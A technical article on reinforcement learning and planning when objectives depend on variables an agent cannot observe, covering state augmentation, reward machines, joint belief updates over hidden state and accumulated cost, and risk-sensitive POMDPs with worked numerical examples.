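# Objectives that depend on variables the agent cannot observe: belief-state and history-based augmentation

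## Objectives that need memory, and agents that cannot see what they are scored on

State augmentation is a technique in planning and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from numerical feedback) for objectives that depend on the past. Some scores depend on a quantity that builds up while the agent works, such as how much of a task it has finished or how much damage it has done. Adding that quantity to the description of the current situation lets standard methods compute the score one step at a time. The technique assumes that the agent can observe this quantity. When a sensor is missing or unreliable, the agent cannot observe it and has to act on what its past actions and observations reveal.

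### Rewards on the current state

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in a state *s*, the agent picks an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that helps predict the next state. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that this is a property of the model, not of the world, so a modeller who finds that the past still matters can add more information to the state.

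A Markov reward R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is a number that depends only on the step just taken. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward of 1 after *t* steps counts as γ^*t*. The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all chance outcomes, weighted by their probability.

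Suppose a robot moves between a depot and a customer's door. Its owner wants to give a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, but only if the robot collected the parcel earlier. The state records only the robot's location. The robot starts at the door and can walk, collect or hand over, and its first attempt to hand over ends the run. Handing over at the door looks the same in this state whether or not the robot has been to the depot, so no single reward for that step works. If the reward is 1, the robot does best by trying to hand over immediately without a parcel, for a return of 1. Walking to the depot, collecting the parcel, walking back and handing it over earns the same reward three steps later, which at γ = 0.9 is worth only 0.729. If the reward is 0, real deliveries earn nothing either. The policy has the same problem, since at the door the robot should walk if it has no parcel and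 hand over if it has one, and its location does not tell it which to do.

One bit of memory, *m*, fixes both faults. It starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the robot collects the parcel, and the state is now the pair (location, *m*). The reward is 1 for handing over at (door, 1) and 0 at (door, 0), so the robot gets nothing for handing over empty-handed. The best policy walks from (door, 0), collects at (depot, 0), walks from (depot, 1) and hands over at (door, 1), for a return of 0.729.

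This repair works in general. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) study rewards that depend on the whole sequence of states so far. They credit Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) with the idea of translating such a problem into an MDP with expanded states. A policy for this expanded model, or unfolding, corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original problem and has the same value. The drawback is that the unfolding has more states. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must not let mail sit undelivered for more than ten minutes. The state must then record how long the mail has waited, and tracking every possible waiting time multiplies the number of states.

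Tasks of this kind are common. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. When they sampled random tasks in small environments, they found such tasks in nearly every setting they tried. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the only acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. A Markov reward that makes both of these policies optimal makes each action optimal in each state, so using the same action in both states becomes optimal too. Another example is "always move the same direction" on a grid where the state is the position. Memory helps here, as it does with the parcel, because once the state records the first direction, a designer can reward the agent for keeping to it.

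### Progress, harm and budget

The objective variable is whatever the score depends on beyond the current environment state, and it has to be added to the state. Most of the literature deals with three kinds.

| Objective variable | Starts at | After each step | A score that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress, *u* | the first stage | moves to the stage that the latest events call for | pay for a delivery only after a collection |
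| Accumulated harm or cost, *c* | 0 | *c′* = *c* + cost of the step | penalise a run whose total damage passes a limit |
| Remaining budget, *b* | the allowance *B* | *b′* = *b* − cost of the step | count a success only if *b* never falls below 0 |

An agent that minimises the expected sum of costs does not need to remember its running total, because its later actions cannot change the costs it has already incurred. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, treat the wider problem of minimising the expected value of U(total cost), where U is any increasing function. When U is nonlinear, the cost so far can affect which action is best. If U squares the total, for example, one more unit of cost adds 1 to the score of an agent that has accumulated no cost and 21 to the score of an agent that has accumulated 10. If the agent can observe everything,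 the remedy is again to add the cost so far to the state.

When the allowance *B* is fixed, the remaining budget *b* = *B* − *c* carries the same information as the accumulated cost *c*. The remaining budget is more convenient when one policy must work for many allowances. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state and shows that the enlarged problem obeys the Bellman equation, which defines a state's value recursively from the next reward and the next state's value. A designer can obtain one policy for a set of budgets by drawing the starting budget at random during training.

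Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that limits on fuel or total exposure are budgets, but that excessive joint torque in a simulated walker signals that the gait is going wrong now and uses up no allowance. For such signals they use a rule that looks only at the current state and action and cuts the credit for future reward after a violation. They also show that this rule cannot reproduce exact budget accounting on each run unless the accumulated cost is in the state.

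### Reward machines

The standard way to represent task progress is a reward machine, a finite automaton that *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines in full. It consists of a finite set of machine states U with a starting state, a set of terminal states, a rule for moving between states, and a rule for assigning rewards. At each step, a labelling function L(*s*, *a*, *s′*) gives the machine the set of named events that truly occurred, such as "picked up coffee" or "reached the office", rather than the raw environment state. The machine moves from *u* to *u′* according to those events and outputs the reward attached to the move.

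In their running example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its starting state until the robot gets coffee, then moves to a second state. In that state, reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward. Without the decorations, this is the parcel problem, with the machine's state serving as the bit *m*. The rewards are Markov over pairs (*s*, *u*), so an ordinary learning algorithm works on the pairs.

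A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can express conditions, loops and sequences, but it cannot count without bound. It cannot, for instance, reward the agent according to how many times it has visited a room. Harm and budgets are therefore usually added to the state as numbers. A reward machine also depends on correct labels. The coffee robot's machine keeps the right state only because its event detectors never make mistakes. According to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a perfect labelling function must supply labels that preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the task.

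### Hidden states, histories and beliefs

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives an observation at each step, and this observation may not determine the state. An MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state. In the office example of Boutilier and colleagues, a sensor checks for waiting mail. In the mailroom, it reports mail 92% of the time when there is some and 5% of the time when there is none. Outside the mailroom, it always reports none. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, trace the POMDP model to Åström in 1965, its algorithms to Smallwood and Sondik in 1973, and its spread through artificial intelligence to Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra in 1998.

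The history is the sequence of the agent's past actions and observations, and it is the only information a policy can use. The belief is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. The agent updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. When the objective is an ordinary expected sum of rewards, the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the agent can choose as well using the belief alone as it could using the full history.

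### Visible, computable or hidden

An agent may be able to observe the environment state but not the objective variable, or the reverse. For example, it may see its surroundings perfectly but not know how much harm it has done, or it may know its exact remaining budget while perceiving very little of its environment.

Language-model agents can be shown the budget that their objective depends on. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained models under limits on tokens, tool calls or steps. The task is a POMDP, but the prompt states the total and remaining budget at every turn, with the exact amount used by the last action already deducted. Seeing these figures was not enough for untrained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which struggled to succeed within budget. Models trained with the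 best rewards that penalised exceeding the budget did substantially better than both the untrained models and models trained for task success alone, which saw the same figures.

In other problems, the agent does not observe the variable but can compute it from its history using a rule it knows. The parcel robot can do this if collecting always succeeds, because it only has to remember that it collected the parcel. The same holds for accumulated cost when each cost depends only on what the agent observes.

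An agent may not know the rule. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a mining robot that must dig up gold and bring it to a depot. The robot sees its position, and the same cells always yield gold, so its history determines whether it has any. But it cannot access the labelling function or reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, and it gives one worthless cell a 0.6 chance of holding gold. Li and colleagues prove that showing the agent the true labels makes no difference to optimal behaviour when the environment state is fully visible, but can make a difference under partial observability. The mining robot can therefore overcome its ignorance by training on true rewards.

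Other agents can neither see the variable nor compute it. Suppose the parcel robot's gripper fails one time in five, and no sensor reports the failure. The robot always knows where it is, so only the bit *m* is hidden. After one attempt to collect the parcel, its belief that it holds the parcel is 0.8. Going straight to the door then gives an expected return of 0.8 × 0.729, or 0.583. A second attempt takes another step but raises the belief to 0.96 and the expected return to 0.630. A third lowers the expected return to 0.586. So the robot should try twice and then go to the door, without knowing whether it holds the parcel. With a working sensor, it would keep trying until it held the parcel, and its expected return would be 0.711.

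The difficulty can arise even when the agent observes the full physical state. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, consider an agent with two objectives whose score is the smaller of its two totals. One opening move gives a reward of 4 on either objective with equal probability. Both outcomes lead to the same visible state, where the agent chooses which objective receives another 4. An agent that saw the first reward chooses the other objective and always scores 4. An agent that did not see it has to guess, scoring 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. A different opening move gives a certain 3 on each objective, which is the better choice only if the agent cannot see its rewards. A policy that was optimal in training can therefore be the wrong one to deploy if the agent no longer sees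 its rewards.

### Rewards that exist unseen

In all these hidden cases the owner can still say exactly how well the agent did. Boutilier and colleagues build the separation into their definitions: value is a function of the system trajectory, the states and actions that actually occurred, while a policy is a function of the observable history. The expected value of a policy π is

EV(π) = Σ V(*h*) · Pr(*h* | π),

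where the sum runs over system trajectories *h*. V may depend on anything that happened. The agent's choices may depend only on what it saw. Abel and colleagues make a related point about design, noting that the person who sets a task may know far more about it than the agent is able to perceive.

Monitored MDPs formalize this separation. The environment produces a reward at every step, and a second process, the monitor, either shows the agent that reward or hides it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task is unchanged. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to switch monitoring on, for a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell without pressing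 the button, which earns the agent a reward it never sees. To learn this, however, the agent must first press the button. If some reward can never be observed, no amount of experience can guarantee that the agent finds the best policy.

This matters less in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent needs rewards only while it learns. Vamplew and Foale cite robots whose training relied on thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers to measure reward. Ordinarily, the finished policy can run without this equipment. But when the score depends on an accumulated total, the finished policy still takes that total as an input, and removing the equipment leaves it without that input.

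When an agent cannot see its objective variable, we need to ask what it should track instead and what it cannot recover however much it tracks. A belief about the environment state alone may leave out how much harm the agent has done or how far its task has come. Even with the best use of memory, the parcel robot cannot get from 0.630 to 0.711. For some objectives, the obstacle is computation as well as missing information. Fijalkow and colleagues recall that no algorithm can even approximate, for every POMDP, the highest probability of reaching a target.

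## Adding the hidden variable to the state and tracking a joint belief

State augmentation still works when the agent cannot observe the objective variable, but the enlarged model is a POMDP instead of an MDP. The agent needs a joint belief, which is a probability distribution over the environment state and the objective variable together.

### Building the enlarged model

Here *s* is the environment state and *m* is the objective variable, such as the harm so far or the state of a reward machine. The modeller supplies a starting value *m*₀ and an update rule *m′* = *f*(*m*, *s*, *a*, *s′*). For accumulated harm, *f* adds the harm of the step to *m*. For a reward machine, *f* applies the labelling function to the step and uses the resulting label to update the machine's state. The unfolding, which the literature often calls the product POMDP, has four parts.

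1. Its states are the pairs (*s*, *m*). At the start, the pair (*s*, *m*₀) has the probability that *s* had in the original model.
2. Its actions are the original ones. Action *a* leads from (*s*, *m*) to (*s′*, *f*(*m*, *s*, *a*, *s′*)) with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*).
3. Its observations are also the original ones. After action *a*, the pair (*s′*, *m′*) produces observation *o* with probability O(*o* | *s′*, *a*), whatever *m′* is.
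4. Its reward R((*s*, *m*), *a*, *s′*) may depend on *m*.

Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, use this construction for tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always avoid the hazard and eventually inspect the site". An automaton that accepts or rejects each run supplies *m*. They prove that every policy has the same expected reward in the product as in the original model, and that the probability of completing the task equals the expected value of a final reward, which is 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Both results hold because the sequence of environment states and actions determines every value of *m*, so each run of the original model matches exactly one run of the product, with the same probability.

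The observations stay the same, so the possible histories and the agent's available policies do too. Showing *m* to the agent gives it more policies and so makes the problem easier. In *Model-free Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents for Complex Tasks* (2023), for example, the policy receives the sequence of automaton states as well as the observations. The justification is that an agent that fully knows the task can derive those states, but it can do so only if it can also tell which events occurred. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) keep the reward machine's state hidden and let the agent observe only *s*.

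The objective variable can be uncertain from the start. Before the agent acts, the automaton in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) reads the events that hold in the initial state. If the agent does not know where it starts, it may not know the automaton's first state either, and the two uncertainties are linked.

### Updating the joint belief

Let *b*(*s*, *m*) be the probability that the joint belief gives to a pair. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief is

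*b′*(*s′*, *m′*) = β · O(*o* | *s′*, *a*) · Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*, *m*),

where the sum runs over the pairs (*s*, *m*) for which *f*(*m*, *s*, *a*, *s′*) = *m′*. The agent moves the probability of each old pair to the new pairs it can lead to, and then multiplies each new pair's probability by how likely that pair was to produce the observation. The constant β makes the results add up to 1. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the same rule for ordinary states, where β is 1 divided by the probability of the observation.

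The expected reward of the next step averages over everything the agent does not know:

ρ(*b*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) · P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · R((*s*, *m*), *a*, *s′*),

where the sum runs over all *s*, *m* and *s′*. For the parcel robot with the unreliable gripper, each attempt to collect the parcel moves four fifths of the remaining probability from (depot, 0) to (depot, 1). When the robot reaches the door, its expected reward for handing over is simply *b*(door, 1).

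An observation can change the belief about *m* even if it does not depend on *m* directly. Suppose a machine is in good or bad mode, with probability 0.5 each, and the mode never changes. Every operation in bad mode adds one unit of harm, which no sensor detects. The agent runs two operations. The joint belief always assigns probability 0.5 to each of two pairs, which are (good, 0) and (bad, 0) at the start, (good, 0) and (bad, 1) after the first operation, and (good, 0) and (bad, 2) after the second.

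The agent now runs a test that identifies the mode correctly 90% of the time, and the result is "good". The update multiplies the probability of (good, 0) by 0.9 and that of (bad, 2) by 0.1, which gives 0.45 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of 2 units of harm has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, and the expected harm has fallen from 1 unit to 0.2, although the test measured only the mode.

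### Why separate beliefs are not enough

Suppose the agent instead keeps separate beliefs about the mode and the harm. After two operations, both can be correct, with probability 0.5 each for good and bad, and 0.5 each for 0 and 2 units of harm. Multiplying them gives 0.25 to each of four pairs, including (good, 2) and (bad, 0), which cannot occur. When the test reads "good", the probability of the good mode rises to 0.9, but the probability of 2 units of harm stays at 0.5. If an independent second test also reads "good", that probability is still 0.5 under the separate beliefs, but about 0.012 under the joint belief.

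Separate beliefs can cause errors even without a test. Suppose the agent splits its belief into one about the machine and one about the harm after the first operation, when the harm is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The product of the two beliefs gives some probability to a good machine that has done 1 unit of harm and to a bad one that has done none. After the second operation, the agent gives probability 0.5 to a total of 1 unit, which is impossible.

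In this example, the agent could avoid the problem by remembering how many operations it has run, because a bad machine's harm always equals that number. But if the machine could break down at an unknown moment, the number of operations and the current mode would no longer determine the harm.

Hidden variables that affect each other usually become correlated. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 2013) gives an example in which the variables start out independent and have few direct links. All of them are correlated by the third time step, and with an observation they become correlated in only two steps. An exact joint belief then needs a probability for every combination of their values. Boyen and Koller save computation by replacing the joint belief after each update with a product of beliefs about separate parts of the system.

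Boyen and Koller also prove that if each replacement adds an error of at most ε, the expected error never exceeds ε divided by the mixing rate. The mixing rate is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two different states. This overlap makes old errors fade. But a good machine and a bad machine never move to the same next state, and harm totals of 0 and 5 cannot become equal after one more unit. The mixing rate is then 0, and the bound gives no guarantee. They advise against splitting highly correlated variables, which for a hidden total means keeping it in the same joint belief as whatever drives it.

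### Why the joint belief is enough

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions under which an agent can replace its history with a summary. The summary and the next action must together determine the expected reward of the next step and the probabilities of the next summary. A summary that meets both conditions is a sufficient statistic.

The joint belief meets both conditions. The formula for ρ(*b*, *a*) gives the expected reward. The belief also gives the probability of each observation, and the update rule turns each observation into a definite next belief. The best achievable expected return V(*b*) therefore obeys the Bellman equation

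V(*b*) = max over *a* of [ρ(*b*, *a*) + γ Σ Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*) · V(*b*ₐₒ)],

where the sum runs over observations and *b*ₐₒ is the belief after action *a* and observation *o*.

For a task with a fixed number of steps, the proof works backwards from the last step. There, the best action is the one with the highest ρ(*b*, *a*), so two histories with the same joint belief have the same value. At the step before, the immediate reward, the observation probabilities and the values that follow all depend on the history only through *b*. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) calls the finite-horizon result well established and states it for a class of state spaces that includes the real numbers, so the result also covers harm that accumulates in arbitrary amounts.

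The two conditions also show what smaller summaries lack. A belief about *s* alone meets the second condition, because neither the next environment state nor the next observation depends on *m*. It can predict what the agent will see but can still fail to predict the score. At the door, the parcel robot is certain of its location however many times it tried to collect the parcel, but its expected reward for handing over is 0.8 after one attempt and 0.96 after two. A belief about *m* alone fails the second condition. For example, knowing that the machine's harm is 0 before the first operation does not tell the agent how likely that operation is to add harm.

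Hauskrecht notes that even an ordinary belief about the current state is not sufficient when observations or actions are delayed. A larger state can help here too. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that an MDP whose state the agent observes after a constant delay reduces to a fully observable MDP on an augmented state.

Planning must also use beliefs, not the value each pair would have if the agent could observe it. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) treats the product as a fully observable MDP to find "success states", from which an agent that sees the state can complete the task with probability 1. Zhou and colleagues show that rewarding an agent for reaching such states can be too optimistic. In their example, two states look the same to the agent, and each allows certain success if the agent knows which one it is in. One state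 requires an action that leads to permanent failure in the other, so an agent that gives both states some probability has no policy that is certain to succeed.

### The shape of the value function

There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a planner cannot compute the value of each one separately. For a finite number of steps, it does not have to. Hauskrecht presents a result by Sondik that the value function is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it is the highest of a finite number of flat surfaces:

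Vᵢ(*b*) = max over α in Γᵢ of Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) · α(*s*, *m*).

Here *i* is the number of steps left, and Γᵢ is a finite set of lists α, each with one number per pair. Each list belongs to a plan that fixes the first action and what to do after every possible observation. The number α(*s*, *m*) is the plan's expected return if the true pair is (*s*, *m*). The plan's value under belief *b* is the average of these numbers weighted by *b*, so it is linear in *b*. The agent chooses the best plan, so V is the maximum of these linear functions.

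The belief update preserves this linearity. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation, but the Bellman equation multiplies the value of each updated belief by that same probability, so the two cancel.

Suppose the agent in the machine example has one decision left, whether to accept a penalty of 1 per unit of harm or pay 0.6 to have all the harm repaired. If *p* is the probability of 2 units of harm, accepting the penalty is worth −2*p* and repair is worth −0.6. The value function is the higher of these two lines, which cross at *p* = 0.3. After the test reads "good", the joint belief has *p* = 0.1, so the agent accepts an expected penalty of 0.2. An agent with separate beliefs still has *p* = 0.5, so it pays 0.6 for a repair that is probably unnecessary.

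Because the value function is convex, free information never lowers the agent's expected return. Without the test, the agent chooses the repair and gets −0.6. With the test, half the readings are "good" and lead to −0.2. The other half are "bad", which raises *p* to 0.9, so the agent chooses the repair and gets −0.6. The average is −0.4, so the test raises the expected return by 0.2. The test doesn't help the agent with separate beliefs, because that agent chooses the repair whatever the reading.

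The number of linear pieces can grow quickly. If there are |A| actions and |Θ| observations, one update can turn |Γ| lists into |A| · |Γ|^|Θ| lists. With two actions and two observations, a single list can become 2, 8, 128, 32,768, and then more than two billion lists over five updates. A planner can discard lists that are not the best for any belief, but Hauskrecht reports that identifying all the useful ones is itself intractable. Adding *m* makes each list longer, with one entry for every combination of *s* and *m*, but it does not change the formula because *m* adds no actions or observations.

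For a discounted task with no final step, the optimal value function may have infinitely many pieces, but a planner can approximate it by repeating the update. If two successive value functions differ by at most ε at every belief, the newer one is within γε/(1 − γ) of the optimum, by Hauskrecht's bound. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.09.

### When the agent sees its rewards

The standard belief update uses actions and observations but ignores rewards. In *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Izadi and Precup (2005) argue that rewards can help an agent identify the hidden state. In experiments on several standard problems, they found that including rewards in the update could improve solutions and speed up planning.

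If the agent sees its reward, the reward is an observation, and the agent must use it to update the joint belief. The update then keeps only the transitions that would have produced that reward. Suppose the machine's owner imposes a visible penalty as soon as the total harm reaches 2 units. After the second operation, the agent knows from a penalty that the machine is bad and has done 2 units of harm, or from the absence of one that the machine is good and has done none. The standard update would leave the probabilities at 0.5 in both cases.

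If the agent sees a reward that depends on *m*, the third part of the construction also changes, because the agent's observations now depend on *m*. The modeller therefore has to decide which rewards the agent will see once it is in use. The planner can use the reward function to calculate ρ(*b*, *a*) even if the agent never sees a reward, but it should update the belief only on rewards the agent will see.

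### When the agent can ignore the objective variable

An agent that cares only about an expected sum does not need its running total, and this still holds when the environment state is hidden. Suppose each reward depends only on the environment state and the action. Given a history *h*, the expected total splits into two parts:

E[total | *h*] = E[rewards so far | *h*] + E[future rewards | *h*].

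The agent may not know the first part, but no later action can change it. The second part depends on *h* only through the belief about *s*, if the agent's observations do not depend on the total. So the best action is the same whatever the agent believes about its total so far. *Multivariate Utility Optimization* (Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer, 2019) attributes this to the linearity of expectation, which means that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

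Suppose the agent can run a third operation for a benefit of 0.3, and each unit of harm carries a penalty of 1. After one "good" reading, the machine is bad with probability 0.1, so the operation adds an expected 0.1 units of harm and is worth running, regardless of the harm already done. Past harm does matter if the owner penalises only runs with more than 2 units of harm, because one more unit then triggers the penalty for an agent that has already done 2 units but not for one that has done 1. Bäuerle and Rieder's general method for nonlinear utilities of the total uses a joint distribution over the state and the total.

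The argument also assumes that the agent optimises the average outcome. *On Robust Control of Partially Observed Uncertain Systems with Additive Costs* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2022) studies agents that minimise the highest total cost that could occur. These agents need information about past costs even when the objective is a plain sum. Suppose the history leaves two possibilities: state A with a past cost of 5, or state B with a past cost of 0. The agent has one action left to choose.

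| | Next cost in A | Next cost in B | Worst next cost | Worst total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action *x* | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Action *y* | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

An agent that considers only future costs chooses *x*, but *y* has the lower worst-case total cost. If A and B were equally likely and the agent minimised expected cost, *x* would be better regardless of past costs, because it adds 1.5 on average and *y* adds 2.

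Dave and colleagues show that the worst-case agent can keep one number for each state that is still possible, instead of every possible pair of state and past cost. That number is the highest past cost consistent with being in the state, minus the highest past cost overall. In this example, it is 0 for A and −5 for B.

### Costs that depend on the starting state

An objective can also depend on a single fact about the past. For example, a robot might have to return to where it started without knowing where that was. *ISC-POMDPs* (Molloy, 2025) studies costs of the form *c*(*x*₀, *x*, *u*), where *x*₀ is the initial state, *x* the current state and *u* the action.

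The objective variable here is *x*₀, and its update rule leaves it unchanged. At the start, the initial and current states are the same, so the joint belief gives probability only to pairs of the form (*x*, *x*). As the robot moves, only the second member of each pair changes. Estimating the current state from the observations so far is called filtering, and using later observations to revise an estimate of an earlier state is called smoothing. On these pairs, the filtering rule also performs smoothing, because each new observation changes the probabilities of the possible starting states.

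The robot needs the joint belief even if the cost depends only on *x*₀. A new observation gives evidence about the current state, so to infer the starting state from it, the robot must know how the two are correlated. A belief about *x*₀ alone does not contain this information, so the robot cannot update it step by step. Molloy criticises an earlier method for using that belief as the state of a belief MDP. The joint belief covers *N*² pairs of states instead of *N* states.

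Molloy tested the method on a grid of 16 cells, which gives 256 pairs of starting and current cells. The agent had to reach the corner nearest to its starting cell, which was equally likely to be any of the 16. Moves failed with probability 0.2. In each direction, the agent's sensor detected a wall with probability 0.8 if there was one and 0.2 if there was not. Molloy also computed a policy for a standard POMDP that treated every corner as a goal, because a standard POMDP cannot express this objective. Over 10,000 runs of ten steps, the agent that tracked pairs reached the correct corner 8,031 times, compared with 4,116 for the standard agent.

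The agent that tracked pairs sometimes took extra steps to work out where it had started, while the other agent headed for a nearby corner once it was confident of its current position. Even the agent that tracked pairs rarely identified its exact starting cell, giving the true cell an average probability of only 0.296 at the end of a run. It did not need the exact cell, because all four cells in a quarter of the grid share the same nearest corner. Because the two agents had different objectives, the gap in their results measures the effect of leaving the starting state out of the objective, not how much worse an agent with the right objective would do if it kept separate beliefs about its starting and current positions.

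## Running totals the agent cannot see: accumulated cost and harm

An agent that minimises an expected sum of costs can ignore the cost it has already accumulated, but not when the score is nonlinear in the total. A designer may apply a curved utility U to the total cost, so that one disastrous run counts for more than several bad ones, or may count a run as a success only if its total stays within a cap. Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham (2016), in *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations*, express the cap as a utility function too, a step that is constant up to the cap and zero beyond it.

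### Same state, different totals

Suppose a robot without a dosimeter inspects a reactor. The run succeeds if the robot absorbs at most 6 units of radiation in total. Two corridors lead to the control room. The first always gives a dose of 3. The second gives 1 or 5 with equal probability, and which dose the robot receives does not affect anything that happens later. The robot can leave the control room by the stairs, which always give a dose of 3, or by the lift, which gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4.

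| Way in | Dose so far | Chance of success by the stairs | Chance of success by the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First corridor | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second corridor | 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The robot should take the stairs if it came through the first corridor and the lift if it came through the second. In both cases it knows exactly where it is, so its belief about its location is the same. Its expected dose so far is also the same, 3 units, and each exit adds 3 units on average. To choose correctly, the robot needs the whole distribution of its dose.

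### The joint distribution of hidden state and cost so far

Bäuerle and Rieder solve this problem for a general utility. They judge a policy by its certainty equivalent, U⁻¹(E[U(total cost)]), which is the sure cost that is exactly as bad as the uncertain one. If U squares the total, a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability has a certainty equivalent of √50, or about 7.1, although its mean is 5. For a smooth U, the certainty equivalent is roughly

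mean + ½ · (U″/U′) · variance,

with the derivatives taken at the mean. A convex U therefore makes the agent avoid variation in its total, and a concave U makes it seek variation.

In their model, the environment state has a visible part *x* and a hidden part *y*. The cost *c*(*x*, *y*, *a*) depends on both, so the agent cannot work out its total *s* from what it sees. The summary it needs is μ(*y*, *s*), the joint distribution of the hidden state and the accumulated cost, given everything the agent has seen and done. This is the joint belief with the running total as its objective variable. When *y* and *s* take finitely many values, the update after action *a* and a new visible state *x′* is

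μ′(*y′*, *s′*) = Σ *q*(*x′*, *y′* | *x*, *y*, *a*) · μ(*y*, *s*) / Σ *q*(*x′* | *x*, *y*, *a*) · μ(*y*, *s*).

Here *q* gives the transition probabilities. The sum in the numerator runs over the pairs (*y*, *s*) for which *s* + *z* · *c*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = *s′*, and the sum in the denominator runs over all pairs. This is the general joint-belief update, with each possible hidden pair adding the cost it would have caused. The denominator is the probability of seeing *x′*, which depends on the hidden state but not on the total, because the total does not affect what the agent sees.

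Bäuerle and Rieder prove by induction on the number of steps that this rule gives the correct conditional distribution under every policy. The update does not depend on the utility U, so a robot with a cap on its dose and one that minimises its squared dose would track the same distribution.

The discount weight *z* starts at 1 and is multiplied by the discount factor γ at each step, so a cost after *n* steps adds γ^*n* times its face value to the total. In an ordinary discounted problem, the agent can ignore *z* because it scales all future costs equally and so doesn't affect which choice is best. With a nonlinear U, it can. Suppose U squares the total, the agent has accumulated a cost of 1, and its last choice is between a sure cost of 1.1 and a gamble on 0 or 2 with equal probability. At *z* = 1, the expected squares are 4.41 for the sure cost and 5 for the gamble, so the sure cost is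 better. At *z* = 0.1, they are 1.232 and 1.22, so the gamble is better. Without discounting, *z* stays at 1 and the agent can drop it.

The utility of a sum does not split into one charge per step. Bäuerle and Rieder therefore charge nothing during the run and settle the whole account at the end. With no steps left, the value is the expected utility of the total:

V₀(*x*, μ, *z*) = Σ U(*s*) · μ(*y*, *s*).

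With more steps left, it is

Vₙ₊₁(*x*, μ, *z*) = min over *a* of Σ Pr(*x′* | *x*, μ, *a*) · Vₙ(*x′*, μ′, γ*z*),

where the sum runs over the next visible states. This is a Bellman equation with a running cost of zero. Costs affect the value only by shifting probability towards higher totals in μ. At the start, μ gives probability only to *s* = 0, and *z* is 1. An optimal policy needs to know only *x*, μ and *z*.

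The table above shows the last step of this calculation for the reactor. With U equal to 1 for totals above 6 and 0 otherwise, V₁ is the smaller of the two failure probabilities, which is 0 after the first corridor and 0.4 after the second. Bäuerle and Rieder's theorem assumes a continuous, strictly increasing U, which excludes this step function. But with finitely many states, actions and time steps, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so a best one exists and the same backward calculation finds it.

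Bäuerle and Rieder also extend the result to tasks without a final step, provided γ is below 1 and U is convex or concave. A single decision function of *x*, μ and *z* is then optimal at every step, although the agent may behave differently late in the run, when *z* is small.

In the worked example, a person selling a house receives one offer per period and must accept or reject it. An unknown parameter θ determines both how high offers tend to be and how much each period of waiting costs, and the seller never sees that cost. Each offer is therefore evidence about the costs the seller has already run up. The best rule is to accept the first offer that reaches a reservation level, which depends on the number of periods left and on the joint distribution of θ and the accumulated cost. With one period left, the reservation level is the price that gives the same expected utility as waiting for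 the final offer. The joint distribution is easy to store in this example because the cost after *n* rejections is *n* times the cost per period, so a belief about θ and a count of rejections are enough.

### When a smaller summary is enough

If the cost depends only on the visible state and the action, the agent can compute the running total itself. Bäuerle and Rieder show that the joint distribution then separates into the ordinary belief about *y* and a single known number *s*.

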